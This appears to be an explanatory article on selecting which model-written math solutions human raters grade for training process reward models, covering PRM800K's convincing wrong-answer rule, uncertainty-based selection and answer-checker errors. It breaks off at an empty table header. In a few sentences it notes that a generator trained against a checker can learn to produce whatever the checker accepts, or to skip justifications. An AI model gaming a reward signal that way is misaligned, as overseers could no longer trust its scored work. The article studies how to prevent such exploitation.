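# Choosing which model solutions human raters grade step by step

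## What raters grade and why the choice of solutions matters

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model that reads a worked solution, usually to a mathematics problem, and estimates the probability that each step is correct. It learns to do this from solutions that people have marked by hand. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two main uses for a PRM. It can rank candidate solutions so that a system returns the best one, or it can supply the rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A language model can write solutions much faster than people can mark them, so a project that trains a PRM on human marks has to choose which solutions people will see.

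### Step labels and where grading stops

The language model that writes the solutions is called the generator. In the best-known project of this kind, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used a version of GPT-4 as the generator. They sampled solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, kept the ones with the right final answer, and fine-tuned the model on those for a single pass. This taught the generator to write one step per line and was not meant to teach it new mathematics.

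A rater then reads the solution line by line and labels each step. OpenAI's raters used three step labels: positive for a step that was correct and advanced the solution, neutral for one that was correct and easy to verify but did not advance it, and negative for one that was wrong or unreasonable. The raters knew the correct final answer, but OpenAI withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing them towards one particular route.

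In an earlier DeepMind project, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) gave raters a simpler task. Raters saw a grade-school problem, a reference solution and a model's attempt, and were asked to identify the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step contained a false statement, or if the step had to be undone to reach the right answer.

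In both projects, grading effectively ended at the first mistake, which is called the first-error rule. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the labels as a string of ones that either runs to the end of the solution or stops at a zero. If a five-step solution first goes wrong at step four, its labels are 1, 1, 1, 0, and step five gets no label. They use the rule because correctness is hard to define after an error, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the same reason. For example, if step four miscalculates a total and step five correctly divides by that total, it is unclear whether step five should count as right. Lightman and colleagues instead used the rule to keep down the cost per solution and to allow a cleaner comparison with models that learn only from final answers.

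In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts with PhD-level training graded university-level proofs from start to finish instead of stopping at the first mistake. Proofs written by models often contain a small slip, such as a notation error, well before the flaw that invalidates the proof, and a rater who stops at the slip never records the flaw. The experts therefore separated fatal errors from recoverable ones. This objection to stopping early is strongest for long proofs. In a short problem with a numerical answer, the first mistake is more often the one that makes the answer wrong.

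### From step labels to a ranking

During training, the PRM predicts a probability *p* that a step is correct. The penalty is −log *p* if the rater marked the step correct and −log(1 − *p*) if the rater marked it wrong, so a confident prediction gets a penalty close to zero if it matches the label and a large one if it doesn't.

The older alternative is the outcome reward model (ORM), which learns only whether the whole solution reached the right final answer. It needs no raters, because a program can compare the last line with an answer key. This final-answer checking has two weaknesses. It gives no hint of where a failed solution went wrong, and it passes solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The second problem is not rare. When Uesato and colleagues trained a model purely on final answers, without any worked examples beyond a handful in the prompt, raters found a reasoning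 error in 19.8% of its solutions that ended correctly. (The figure runs from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to see the error.)

No comparably simple program checks the steps of a solution in ordinary prose. Developers use other language models as graders, and the survey by Zheng and colleagues lists many such schemes, but models still miss errors. In 2026, Kong and colleagues tested leading models on flawed proofs and required them to reject each proof and to locate and explain its flaw. The best result was 55.8%.

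To compare whole solutions, the PRM's step probabilities have to become one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them:

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If the steps of a three-step solution get 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, the solution's score is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.84. Another solution with step scores of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.20 gets only about 0.19, even though its first two steps score slightly higher, because one low step score makes the whole product low.

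Multiplying the step probabilities suits the first-error rule. A PRM trained only on labels up to the first mistake learns, in effect, the probability that a step is right given that every earlier step was right, and the product of those probabilities is the probability that the whole solution is right. Multiplication would suit the DeepMind labels less well, because Uesato and colleagues marked every step after the first major mistake as incorrect. Each probability therefore already covers all the steps so far, and multiplying them would count doubt about an early step several times.

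Multiplying the step probabilities also puts long solutions at a slight disadvantage. A solution with three steps at 0.98 each scores 0.94, while one with twenty such steps scores 0.67. Using the lowest step probability as the score avoids this, but it made little difference in OpenAI's tests, where 78.2% of problems were solved with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

Those percentages come from best-of-N, the usual test of a reward model. The generator writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores each one, and only the highest-scoring one counts. Lightman and colleagues ran the test on 500 problems held out of training, with up to 1,860 solutions to each. The PRM beat both the ORM and a majority vote among the final answers, and its lead grew as N rose. Best-of-N is still used on harder problems. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), best-of-N selection with a language model as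 the judge raised accuracy from 71.5% to 90.0% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

Best-of-N is also a harsh test of a reward model, because a larger N gives the generator more chances to produce a wrong solution that the reward model overrates. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, OpenAI's ORM did slightly worse as the number of samples grew. These overrated solutions therefore matter more than one would expect from the reward model's average accuracy, and this affects which solutions are worth grading.

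### More solutions than anyone can grade

The candidate pool is all the solutions sampled from the generator, and raters see a small part of it. Uesato and colleagues drew 96 solutions per problem to train their ORM but had people annotate only three per problem for the PRM. After cleaning, they had 1,560 graded solutions.

OpenAI's dataset, PRM800K, is much larger, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly six solutions per problem and eleven labels per solution. Most of these solutions had wrong answers but high scores from the PRM in use at the time. If the generator had written 1,860 solutions to each problem, as it did for the test problems, it would have produced about 22 million, and the raters would have graded about one in 300.

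Solutions to harder mathematics problems take longer to grade. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), specialists graded every step of 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems. The work took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or about two and a half hours per solution. Giving a single verdict on a whole proof is faster, but a large set still takes many hours. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that people would need at least 1,200 hours to judge its training set of about 20,000 proofs, and it replaced most of that work with agreement between several language models.

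The simplest way to choose solutions from the pool is uniform sampling, which means picking them at random. It is the baseline for every other rule. The graded set resembles what the generator actually writes, but random picks can waste raters' time. Lightman and colleagues give the generator's success rate for several problems. On one, which asks for the average score of a class of 30 students, it was 93.5%, so six solutions picked at random would all have the right answer about two times in three. On a trigonometry problem the success rate was 0.1%, and six random picks would almost certainly all be wrong, whether or not their errors were interesting.

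Active selection, more widely known as active learning, replaces the random draw with a choice based on the current model's scores. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes the central idea that a learning algorithm can reach higher accuracy with fewer labels if it can choose the data it learns from. The approach suits step labelling because unlabelled examples are plentiful and labels are expensive. The selector is the reward model whose scores determine what raters see. It may be the PRM being trained or a separate, smaller model.

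### Why an obvious error teaches little

One of OpenAI's published examples shows what a selector might look for. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball from his bag to hers. What is the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents? After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, and two of them are the colour she gave him, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3.

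The generator made a mistake on this problem that is easy to miss, and OpenAI's PRM accepted the faulty step. The generator correctly counted 5 × 6 = 30 possible exchanges. It then reasoned that five colours give five ways to swap balls of the same colour, and answered 5/30, or 1/6. But Bob can return either of two matching balls, so the right count is ten.

A second solution, invented here for contrast, counts the ten favourable cases correctly but claims that 5 × 6 = 20 and so answers 1/2. Final-answer checking rejects both solutions. A competent PRM, however, can already detect the error in the second without more human labels. OpenAI's model gave a low score to a similar arithmetic error in another problem, where the generator divided 91 by 3 and got 31.

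The arithmetic of training shows how much the two labels differ in value. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, analyse a simplified PRM in which the update from one step is proportional to

(*p* − *y*) × *φ*

where *p* is the predicted probability that the step is correct, *y* is the label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and *φ* is the model's internal representation of the step. Suppose the PRM gives the false multiplication a probability of 0.03 and the faulty count 0.95. A rater marks both steps wrong, so *y* is 0 in each case. The first label then pushes on the model with a factor of 0.03 and the second with a factor of 0.95, about 32 times as much. The sound steps before the error add little in either solution, since the PRM already rates them near 1 and the rater agrees. Yet the rater had to read them all.

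This reasoning holds only if the PRM is already competent and the rater is right. A PRM early in training that gives every step 0.5 learns as much from the false multiplication as from the faulty count. Raters can also miss subtle errors, and a rater who accepts the count of five labels it 1, which pushes the PRM further towards its mistake. Selecting for difficulty therefore raises the value of a good label and probably also the risk of a bad one.

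There is some direct evidence that randomly chosen data soon becomes repetitive. Li and colleagues trained PRMs for problems that combine text and images, using random fractions of a set of 565,000 solutions. Performance rose quickly and then flattened, and training on a random quarter of the data gave results moderately close to training on the full set. But their step labels were estimated automatically, and they attribute much of the plateau to noise in those labels. Performance may flatten at a different point with careful human grading.

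Before raters start work, a project has to decide whether to select solutions at random or rank them by some score. It also has to decide whether to draw them from one generator or from several of different strength, and what share of the graded solutions should be correct. If a model does the selecting, the project must also decide how often to retrain it on the new labels, because the errors it misses may change after raters have graded a few thousand solutions.

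## Selecting wrong-answer solutions that the reward model believes

For most of PRM800K, OpenAI chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. Lightman and colleagues call these convincing wrong-answer solutions. Both criteria can be checked before a rater reads the solution, the first with an answer key and the second by running the PRM.

### The rule as an algorithm

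One round of the procedure has five steps:

1. Sample N solutions to each problem from the generator.
2. Compare each final answer with the answer key and discard the solutions that match it.
3. Score the remaining solutions with the current PRM.
4. Send the K solutions with the highest scores to raters, who mark the steps up to the first mistake.
5. Retrain the PRM on the new labels and start again with fresh samples.

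Suppose the generator writes eight solutions to a problem and five of them reach the right answer. The PRM scores the other three at 0.82, 0.31 and 0.02. With K = 1, a rater sees only the solution that scored 0.82. No rater reads the five solutions with the right answer, even if the PRM gave one of them a very low score.

Sampling a solution takes much less work than grading one, so N, the number sampled, can be large and K, the number graded, can be small. A larger N also makes the selected solutions more convincing to the reward model, since the highest-scoring of 1,000 wrong solutions will usually score higher than the highest-scoring of ten. The ranking slightly favours short solutions, because the score is a product of the steps' probabilities of being correct and each extra step tends to lower it.

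K can apply to each problem separately or to the whole dataset, and OpenAI tried both. For example, suppose problem A has wrong solutions scoring 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, problem B has two scoring 0.30 and 0.05, and raters have time for two solutions. Taking the top solution for each problem gives raters the 0.90 from A and the 0.30 from B. Taking the top two overall gives them the 0.90 and the 0.85, both from A.

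A quota for each problem spreads the labels across all problems, but on some of them the raters will read errors that the PRM has already detected. A single ranking across all problems concentrates the raters' time where the PRM is most mistaken, but it may leave some problems with no labels. It is also more vulnerable to a few defective problems, such as those with a wrong answer in the key. OpenAI did not compare the two versions at full scale because collecting the data twice would have cost too much.

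Not every graded solution was convincing. In one record that OpenAI published from PRM800K, the problem was to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The generator wrote 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which equals 320,000, and then gave 320,000 as its answer. The PRM had scored this solution at about 0.011. OpenAI does not explain why raters received it, but a quota for each problem would produce such cases when all the generator's wrong solutions to a problem are unconvincing.

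### Two phases and ten generations

In phase 1, before OpenAI adopted this rule, the generator proposed several alternatives for the next step of a solution, the rater marked each of them, and the solution continued from one that the rater had accepted. If all the alternatives were wrong, the rater could write a correct step. OpenAI used these labels to begin training the PRM, but the procedure was cumbersome. The alternatives were often nearly identical, and raters spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. Phase 1 produced about 5% of the labels in PRM800K, or roughly 40,000.

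Selection by final answer was also impossible in phase 1, because there was no final answer to check or complete solution to score while a rater was still helping to build the solution. In phase 2, the generator wrote every solution in full before a rater graded it.

Phase 2 consisted of ten rounds, which OpenAI calls generations. In each one, OpenAI sampled new solutions, ranked the wrong ones with its current best PRM, sent the highest-ranked ones to raters, and retrained the PRM before the next round. If the generations were equal in size, each added about 76,000 labels. Raters still marked some alternative steps, but only at the point where a solution first went wrong. For the common-factor problem, the rater marked five versions of the faulty third step, two as negative and three as neutral. The whole task took just over four and a half minutes.

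The work required some expertise, and Lightman (2023) said in a talk about the project, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, that the team ended up recruiting PhD students in mathematics and physics. Each rater first graded the same 30 questions as a screening test. OpenAI also mixed solutions with known labels into each generation to check that the raters' standards did not slip. The raters produced about a million labels on 100,000 solutions, and 800,000 labels remained for training after OpenAI removed the quality checks and unfinished tasks.

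Retraining is meant to keep the ranking up to date. Once raters have marked many errors of one kind, the retrained PRM should score such errors lower, and different errors should rise to the top. It is unclear how much retraining helped. Lightman said that during data collection the team did not know whether the selected labels were more useful than random ones. A later small-scale test estimated that selection reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about 2.6, but it used a single round of selection, and an attempt to add retraining was unstable.

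### How much one label can teach

For example, suppose the PRM rates each step of a ten-step solution at 0.98. The product is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, so by the PRM's estimate the solution is probably right. But if the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong too, so the PRM must have rated at least one incorrect step too highly.

The PRM's ratings give almost no indication of which one. The probability that the first mistake is at step *i* is

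0.98^(*i* − 1) × 0.02

and the probability of a mistake anywhere is about 0.18. Given that there is a mistake, the chance that it first occurs at step one is therefore 10.9%, and this falls slowly to 9.1% at step ten. Information theory measures uncertainty of this kind in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. Ten equally likely positions amount to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a rater who finds the first mistake resolves all of it.

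Much of this value comes from checking the final answer, which takes no rater time. If the PRM's probabilities are accurate, only 18% of solutions with these ratings contain a mistake. A rater who read them without regard to the final answer would mostly confirm what the answer key already implied, and would add only about 0.6 bits of information per solution beyond the key.

Now suppose that step three contains a blatant error, which the PRM rates at 0.02, while the other nine steps stay at 0.98. The PRM already gives step three a probability of about 96% of being the first mistake. The table compares the two cases, assuming that the rater marks the faulty step as wrong.

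| | Error the PRM missed | Error the PRM had found |
|---|---|---|
| PRM's rating of the faulty step | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Uncertainty about where the error is | 3.3 bits | 0.3 bits |
| Log loss on the faulty step | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| Factor in the training update (*p* − *y*) | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The log loss, the training penalty described earlier, is almost 200 times as large for the error that the PRM missed. The training update is 49 times as large, which is a fairer measure of how much more the model changes.

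The figure of 3.3 bits assumes even ratings. Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.90 also multiply to 0.82, but the lowest-rated step then already has a slightly more than half chance of being the wrong one. The uncertainty drops to about 2.4 bits, and if that step is wrong, its log loss is 2.3. The product ranks the two solutions equally, even though the evenly rated one would be more informative to grade. Ranking by the lowest step probability would put the evenly rated solution first.

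The damage that overrated solutions do in best-of-N can also be put into numbers. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, analyse a simplified reward model that either accepts or rejects a solution. Let *q* be the share of the generator's solutions that are right and *α* the share of wrong solutions that the reward model accepts. If it accepts every right solution, then as N grows, the chance of ending up with a right one approaches

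*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *α*)

With *q* at 0.3 and *α* at 0.2, the limit is 68%, and more samples cannot raise it. Halving *α* raises it to 81%. If the model rejects some right solutions but never accepts a wrong one, there is no such limit, and it only needs more samples. Real PRMs give graded scores, so the formula is a simplification, but it explains why a project might concentrate its labels on wrong solutions that score well.

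PRMs still accept many wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues present a comparison in which Qwen-PRM-7B recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of wrong ones. They propose making difficult negative examples without raters, by taking a later step from a solution and presenting it too early as the next step. Combining these examples with a training objective that compares steps in pairs reduced the share of wrong steps accepted on one benchmark from 69.3% to 47.1%. But a premature step can still be true, so it is hard to see how such examples would teach a PRM to notice a miscount.

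### The ball-exchange error

The miscount in the ball-exchange problem described earlier is the kind of error the rule is meant to find. The generator answered 1/6 instead of 1/3 because it counted five favourable exchanges when there are ten.

The reasoning is persuasive because both of its numbers are plausible. The total of 30 exchanges treats the six balls in Bob's bag as separate objects even though two have the same colour, while the five is a count of colours. A reader who checks each statement in isolation may see nothing wrong. (Counting colours throughout does not work either. It gives 5 out of 25, or 1/5, because it ignores the fact that Bob is twice as likely to draw the duplicated colour.)

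The final answer of 1/6 does not match the key, so the rule keeps the solution in the pool. OpenAI's PRM accepted the faulty count, so the solution would rank well above one with an obvious mistake. A rater would then mark the count as negative, and the next round of training would lower the PRM's rating of it. The label does not explain that the count is wrong because Bob has two balls to choose from, so the PRM has to learn that from many similar errors.

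Selecting solutions with wrong answers also helps the rater. OpenAI's raters knew the correct final answer, so they would know from the start that a solution ending in 1/6 contained a mistake. Someone grading a random solution might accept the count, as the PRM did. But a rater who expects an error may blame a sound step, and the penalty for a step rated at 0.98 is just as large when the label is mistaken. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic checking, cites an estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong.

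### Correct solutions that the checker rejects

The rule counts any answer that doesn't match the answer key as wrong, but the program that compares them can fail to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form. *TinyV* (2025) describes one checker that rejects "f(x)=2x" because the key has spaces in it, and another that rejects an interval because the key writes infinity with a plus sign. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers. More than 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were correct, but they recognised only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on one difficult dataset. They did worse on solutions from stronger generators, which solve more of the problems that have complicated answers.

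OpenAI designed its checker to be conservative and acknowledges that it sometimes rejects correct answers. These errors affect selection disproportionately because the PRM then ranks the rejected solutions. The generator solved the problem about a class's average score 93.5% of the time, so about 935 of 1,000 solutions are right and 65 are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report a checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH problems. At that rate, about 97 correct solutions would join the 65 wrong ones, and a good PRM would rank the correct ones highest, so raters could end up reading only correct solutions. The problem should get worse as the PRM improves, since a better PRM separates the two groups more cleanly.

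In practice, the mistakes cluster on certain problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a checker's failures were strongly correlated among eight solutions to the same problem (a coefficient of 0.53, though shared difficulty may explain part of it). The checker works well on most problems but rejects almost every solution to a few. A single ranking across the dataset is therefore risky, because a few problems with awkward answers could take up much of the raters' time. An error in the answer key has the same effect, since every correct solution to that problem then counts as wrong. Lightman estimated that about 6% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, have mistakes in their answers.

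These cases waste labels but do not necessarily make them inaccurate. If the rater marks every step of a correct solution as correct, the labels are accurate, but the PRM learns little from them because it had already rated the steps highly.

The most practical remedy is to have a language model recheck the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. Huang and colleagues did this and raised the share of correct answers recognised by about three points, while keeping precision above 98%. They also found that some language models used as checkers are easy to exploit in reinforcement learning, where the generator can learn to produce whatever the checker accepts. That is less of a concern here, because the generator is not being trained against the checker. A project could also limit the second check to the solutions it is about to send to raters, which would make even an expensive model affordable.

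Raters can catch the remaining cases. OpenAI's raters could report a problem as broken. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, excluded any solution whose final answer didn't match the key but in which annotators found no error. This and other exclusions removed about 15% of the data. Excluding such solutions keeps the dataset clean, but only after annotators have graded them.

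### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Discarding every solution whose final answer matches the answer key also discards those that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench* (2024), human annotators found at least one faulty step in 3.5% of right-answer solutions for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the most difficult set.

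*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes several ways a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. It may find *x* = −5 when the correct value is 5, in a problem that asks only for the absolute value. It may divide by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero and still get the right answer. In what the paper calls a miracle step, the correct result appears after a confused derivation that does not lead to it. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had human annotators look for omitted steps and for logical, calculation and conceptual errors, because the language models they tried, including GPT-4o, were poor at finding such faults.

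A PRM trained under OpenAI's rule will still recognise some of these errors, since a sign error, for example, looks much the same whether or not it affects the final answer. The rule is weaker on faults that seldom change the answer, such as a missing justification, because they are seldom why a solution was selected. This weakness matters little for best-of-N on problems with numerical answers, where any solution with the right answer counts as a success. It matters more when the PRM supplies rewards in reinforcement learning, because the generator may then learn to skip justifications.

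The obvious remedy is to include some right-answer solutions. *LSR-Ben* sampled solutions with both right and wrong answers during annotation and adjusted the mix to keep valid and flawed reasoning roughly in balance. On problems like those in Omni-MATH, a right-answer solution has about an even chance of containing a fault, so random sampling is enough. On GSM8K, a rater would have to read about 29 right-answer solutions to find a faulty one. A project could instead select right-answer solutions that the PRM scores low. Either the reasoning is faulty, or the PRM has scored sound reasoning too low and the rater's labels correct it. But this would still miss the faulty solutions that the PRM scores highly, which resemble sound ones in both answer and score.

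### Problems without an answer key

When asked about proofs at his talk, Lightman said that step-by-step grading suits them well because it does not require a final answer. The selection rule, however, needs a final answer to compare with a key, which proofs and many tasks outside mathematics do not have.

If problems have short answers but no answer key, a project could treat the generator's most frequent answer as correct. Gupta and Joshi include majority voting among the signals that developers use for training without a trusted reference. Majority voting should work tolerably on problems that the generator usually solves. On the trigonometry problem with a 0.1% success rate, however, the most frequent answer is almost certainly wrong. The project would then discard the solutions that reach that answer and might send the rare correct ones to raters as convincing mistakes.

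A language model could also judge each solution in place of the answer key. The survey by Gupta and Joshi cites a test on MATH problems in which such a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Stronger judges will do better, but the wrong solutions a judge accepts are probably among the more convincing ones, so the rule would miss some of the examples it is meant to find. Duan and colleagues avoid the problem by selecting solutions based on the PRM's own uncertainty, which requires no answer key.

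### Many copies of one error

The rule scores each solution separately and ignores how similar the selected ones are. If the generator often counts five exchanges where there are ten, and the PRM accepts this mistake, the top six solutions to the ball-exchange problem may all contain it. The calculation above would assign 3.3 bits to each, even though a project that has seen the first rater's label could guess where the error is in the other five. The PRM's scores do not change until the next retraining, so the ranking does not reflect what raters have found in the meantime. Settles describes this as a general weakness of choosing a batch by taking the highest-ranked examples.

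A cap on solutions per problem limits how often raters grade the same mistake, although the same misconception can also recur across problems. Retraining the reward model more often also helps but takes more computation. Filtering by final answer would help too. If several solutions to one problem all end in 1/6, they probably contain the same mistake, and a project could send only the highest-scoring one to a rater. The checker has already extracted the answers, so the filter would take no extra work, but it would occasionally drop a solution that reached 1/6 through a different mistake.

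The rule can also select only errors that the generator makes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a second model to produce errors. This model rewrites a correct step, and earns +1 if the new step is wrong but the PRM accepts it, 0 if the PRM detects the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM trains at the same time on a mixture of correct steps and rewritten ones. Here too, the errors can become repetitive, because the second model is rewarded for reusing a trick that works. Juneja et al. therefore add a bonus for varied output. They also keep errors from earlier versions of the second model in the PRM's training data so that the PRM does not forget them.

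With their PRM guiding the choice of steps, language models solved on average 3.4 percentage points more problems than with the strongest competing PRM. The gain was 5.3 points on types of problem outside the training data. A program, rather than a person, labelled each altered step as wrong or not by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. Such a program could label a valid alternative as an error, and it can't check steps in problems that have no reference solution. Deliberately altered steps may also differ from the mistakes a generator makes when it is trying to solve a problem, which are the ones OpenAI's raters saw.

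## Selecting by uncertainty, by problem difficulty and without an answer key

The convincing wrong-answer rule needs an answer key and a PRM that can already rank solutions sensibly. A project that has not graded anything has no such PRM. DeepMind's 2022 project used a simpler filter that needs only the key, and some later projects don't use a key either.

### Grading only the problems a generator gets wrong

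Uesato and colleagues took a majority vote among the generator's answers to each training problem. They sent a problem to raters only if the winning answer was wrong, along with three of the generator's solutions to it. Raters graded solutions to 675 problems. After cleaning, 530 problems remained, with 1,560 solutions and 9,856 step labels, or about six labels per solution.

The filter selects problems, and the solutions to each problem are chosen at random. Uesato and colleagues wanted to use a small budget on difficult problems, and they expected three solutions per problem to give a mix of right and wrong ones. Suppose 30% of the generator's solutions to a problem are right and 40% share the same wrong answer. The wrong answer wins the vote, so the problem passes the filter. The probability that three random solutions include at least one right and one wrong is 1 − 0.3³ − 0.7³, or 63%.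 Problems that the generator almost never solves will seldom give such a mix.

The filter requires many samples per problem, but sampling takes little compute and the filter needs no reward model, so a project can use it from the first day. However, it doesn't account for how instructive each solution is, so a rater may receive three solutions with obvious arithmetic errors. It also drops every problem that the generator usually solves, including any convincing wrong solutions to it. On the class-average problem, for example, the vote would match the key, and no rater would see any of the generator's wrong solutions. A PRM that overrates one of those solutions can still pick it in best-of-N.

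Errors in the answer key cause trouble here too. If the key is wrong and the generator reliably finds the right answer, the vote differs from the key and the problem passes. Raters could flag problems as ambiguous, and Uesato and colleagues removed those problems.

They did not compare the filter with a random choice of problems. Among the solutions with right answers that the resulting PRM picked, 3.5% contained a reasoning error, compared with 4.4% for the ORM. But the PRM started from the ORM's parameters and the two were trained on different kinds of label, so the gap is not evidence that the filter helped.

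### Two kinds of uncertainty

Another approach is to grade solutions whose PRM scores are uncertain. This requires a way to measure uncertainty, but no answer key. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data that training can't remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data.

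A process reward model (PRM) can be uncertain about a step because raters disagree about it or because the model has seen too few similar steps. If a step skips part of an argument, some raters will accept it and others won't, so a PRM that gives it 0.5 may be as accurate as any model could be. If a step relies on a theorem that was rare in the training data, the PRM may also give it 0.5, but a few labels on similar steps could resolve the uncertainty. Raters' time is therefore better spent on the second kind of step.

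Comparing probabilities from several PRMs can separate these cases, which a single probability cannot do. If ten PRMs all give a step a 0.5 probability of being correct, they agree that it is a toss-up. If five give it 0.1 and five give it 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the disagreement suggests that the training data was not enough to determine whether the step is correct.

### How ActPRM chooses solutions

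Duan and colleagues built ActPRM, a selection method that uses both kinds of uncertainty. Training many separate PRMs would take a lot of compute, so they put many prediction heads on one language model. Each head is a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation of a step into a probability that the step is correct. To keep the heads from all learning the same thing, they start from different random values, and a penalty discourages them from moving far from those values during training.

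For each step, ActPRM computes the mean *μ* of the heads' probabilities and their standard deviation *σ*, which measures the spread between them. The step counts as uncertain if either of these conditions holds:

max(*μ*, 1 − *μ*) < 0.95

*σ* > 0.005

The first condition tests confidence in whichever label is more likely, so a mean of 0.02 is as confident as a mean of 0.98. Duan and colleagues treat this as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, although a lack of knowledge can also push the mean towards 0.5. The second condition, their measure of epistemic uncertainty, is strict. Four heads that give a step 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99 have a standard deviation of about 0.007, which is enough to classify the step as uncertain.

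ActPRM keeps a solution for labelling if any step up to and including the first predicted error is uncertain. The first predicted error is the first step with a mean below 0.5. Uncertainty about later steps does not count, because those steps would get no label under the first-error rule.

ActPRM alternates between selection and training in small batches. It scores a batch of solutions, drops those it is confident about, obtains labels for the rest and trains on them. Its scores therefore change after every batch, whereas OpenAI retrained its PRM only between its ten generations. An untrained PRM should be uncertain about nearly every solution, so the first batches amount to random selection. The share of solutions kept should then fall as the PRM learns.

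ActPRM keeps a solution if even one step is uncertain, so it favours long solutions. Suppose each step independently has an 8% chance of being uncertain. ActPRM would then keep about 22% of three-step solutions but 53% of nine-step ones. Ranking by the product of step probabilities has the opposite bias, towards short solutions. Because ActPRM uses fixed thresholds, a project also cannot set the number of labels in advance. A team with a fixed number of rater hours would have to adjust the thresholds as it went, or rank the solutions by their most uncertain step.

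### What ActPRM achieved

Duan and colleagues took their labels from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, instead of human raters. It read each solution and reported the first error, without seeing a reference answer. Using a strong model as a stand-in labeller lets researchers compare selection rules without paying people to label steps. They scored each PRM on ProcessBench by F1, here the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones.

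The first experiment used a pool of 100,000 solutions, each to a different problem. A PRM trained on labels for the whole pool reached an F1 of 0.673. ActPRM reached the same score with half as many labels, at which point it was 3.3 points ahead of random selection. By the end of the pool, ActPRM had selected 62.5% of the solutions for labeling and scored 0.680, slightly better than the PRM trained on all the labels.

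Duan and colleagues tested the two conditions separately. Using only the confidence condition or only the spread between heads gave worse results than using both. With the spread alone, performance rose as they added heads, presumably because a handful of heads gives a poor estimate of the spread, and levelled off at about 32.

They chose the two thresholds by trying twelve combinations and comparing their scores on ProcessBench, the same benchmark they used for the reported results, so the reported scores are probably a little too high. Most of the other combinations also beat random selection, so the advantage does not depend on one particular setting. A project with human raters could not run this search, because each combination selects different solutions and would need its own labels.

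In the second experiment, the trained PRM filtered 1,061,763 new solutions in a single pass and kept 563,030, or 53% (the figure in the paper's abstract is 60%). After further training on these, the PRM scored 0.750, ahead of the best earlier PRMs of similar size, which scored 0.743 and 0.735. QwQ-32B itself scored 0.816, so some of the labels must have been wrong.

These scores might only show that the pool was good, so Duan and colleagues also trained two copies of the PRM, one on 256,000 solutions drawn at random from those ActPRM had kept and the other, as a control, on 256,000 drawn at random from the whole pool. The first copy did consistently better. Because ActPRM had kept 53% of the pool, about 136,000 of the solutions in the control set were also ones it had kept as uncertain. A control made up only of rejected solutions would probably have done worse still.

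The copy trained on selected solutions also had a training loss about 0.05 higher. Duan and colleagues take this as a sign that the selected data are harder and more informative. But wrong labels also raise the loss, and QwQ-32B probably mislabels steps more often where a PRM's prediction is uncertain.

They also compared their data with PRM800K. A PRM trained on PRM800K scored 0.575 on ProcessBench, compared with 0.673 for one trained on their 100,000 randomly chosen solutions. They attribute the gap to problem variety, since PRM800K covers only about 12,000 problems. The two datasets also differ in their generators and labellers, so the comparison is weak evidence for any one cause, but it does support spreading labels over many problems.

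Unlike QwQ-32B, human raters can't label a batch while the training program waits, so a project with raters would need much larger batches. The PRM's scores would then be out of date for much of the grading, as they were in OpenAI's generations.

### Five solutions on which the rules disagree

The table applies three selection rules to five invented solutions, each to a different problem. The convincing wrong-answer rule ranks wrong solutions by the product of their step probabilities, and under this rule the raters have time to grade two solutions. The last column applies the filter of Uesato and colleagues, which determines only whether a problem's solutions may be drawn at random.

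| | Mean probability of each step | Largest spread between heads | Final answer | Majority answer to the problem | Convincing wrong-answer rule | ActPRM | Problem filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
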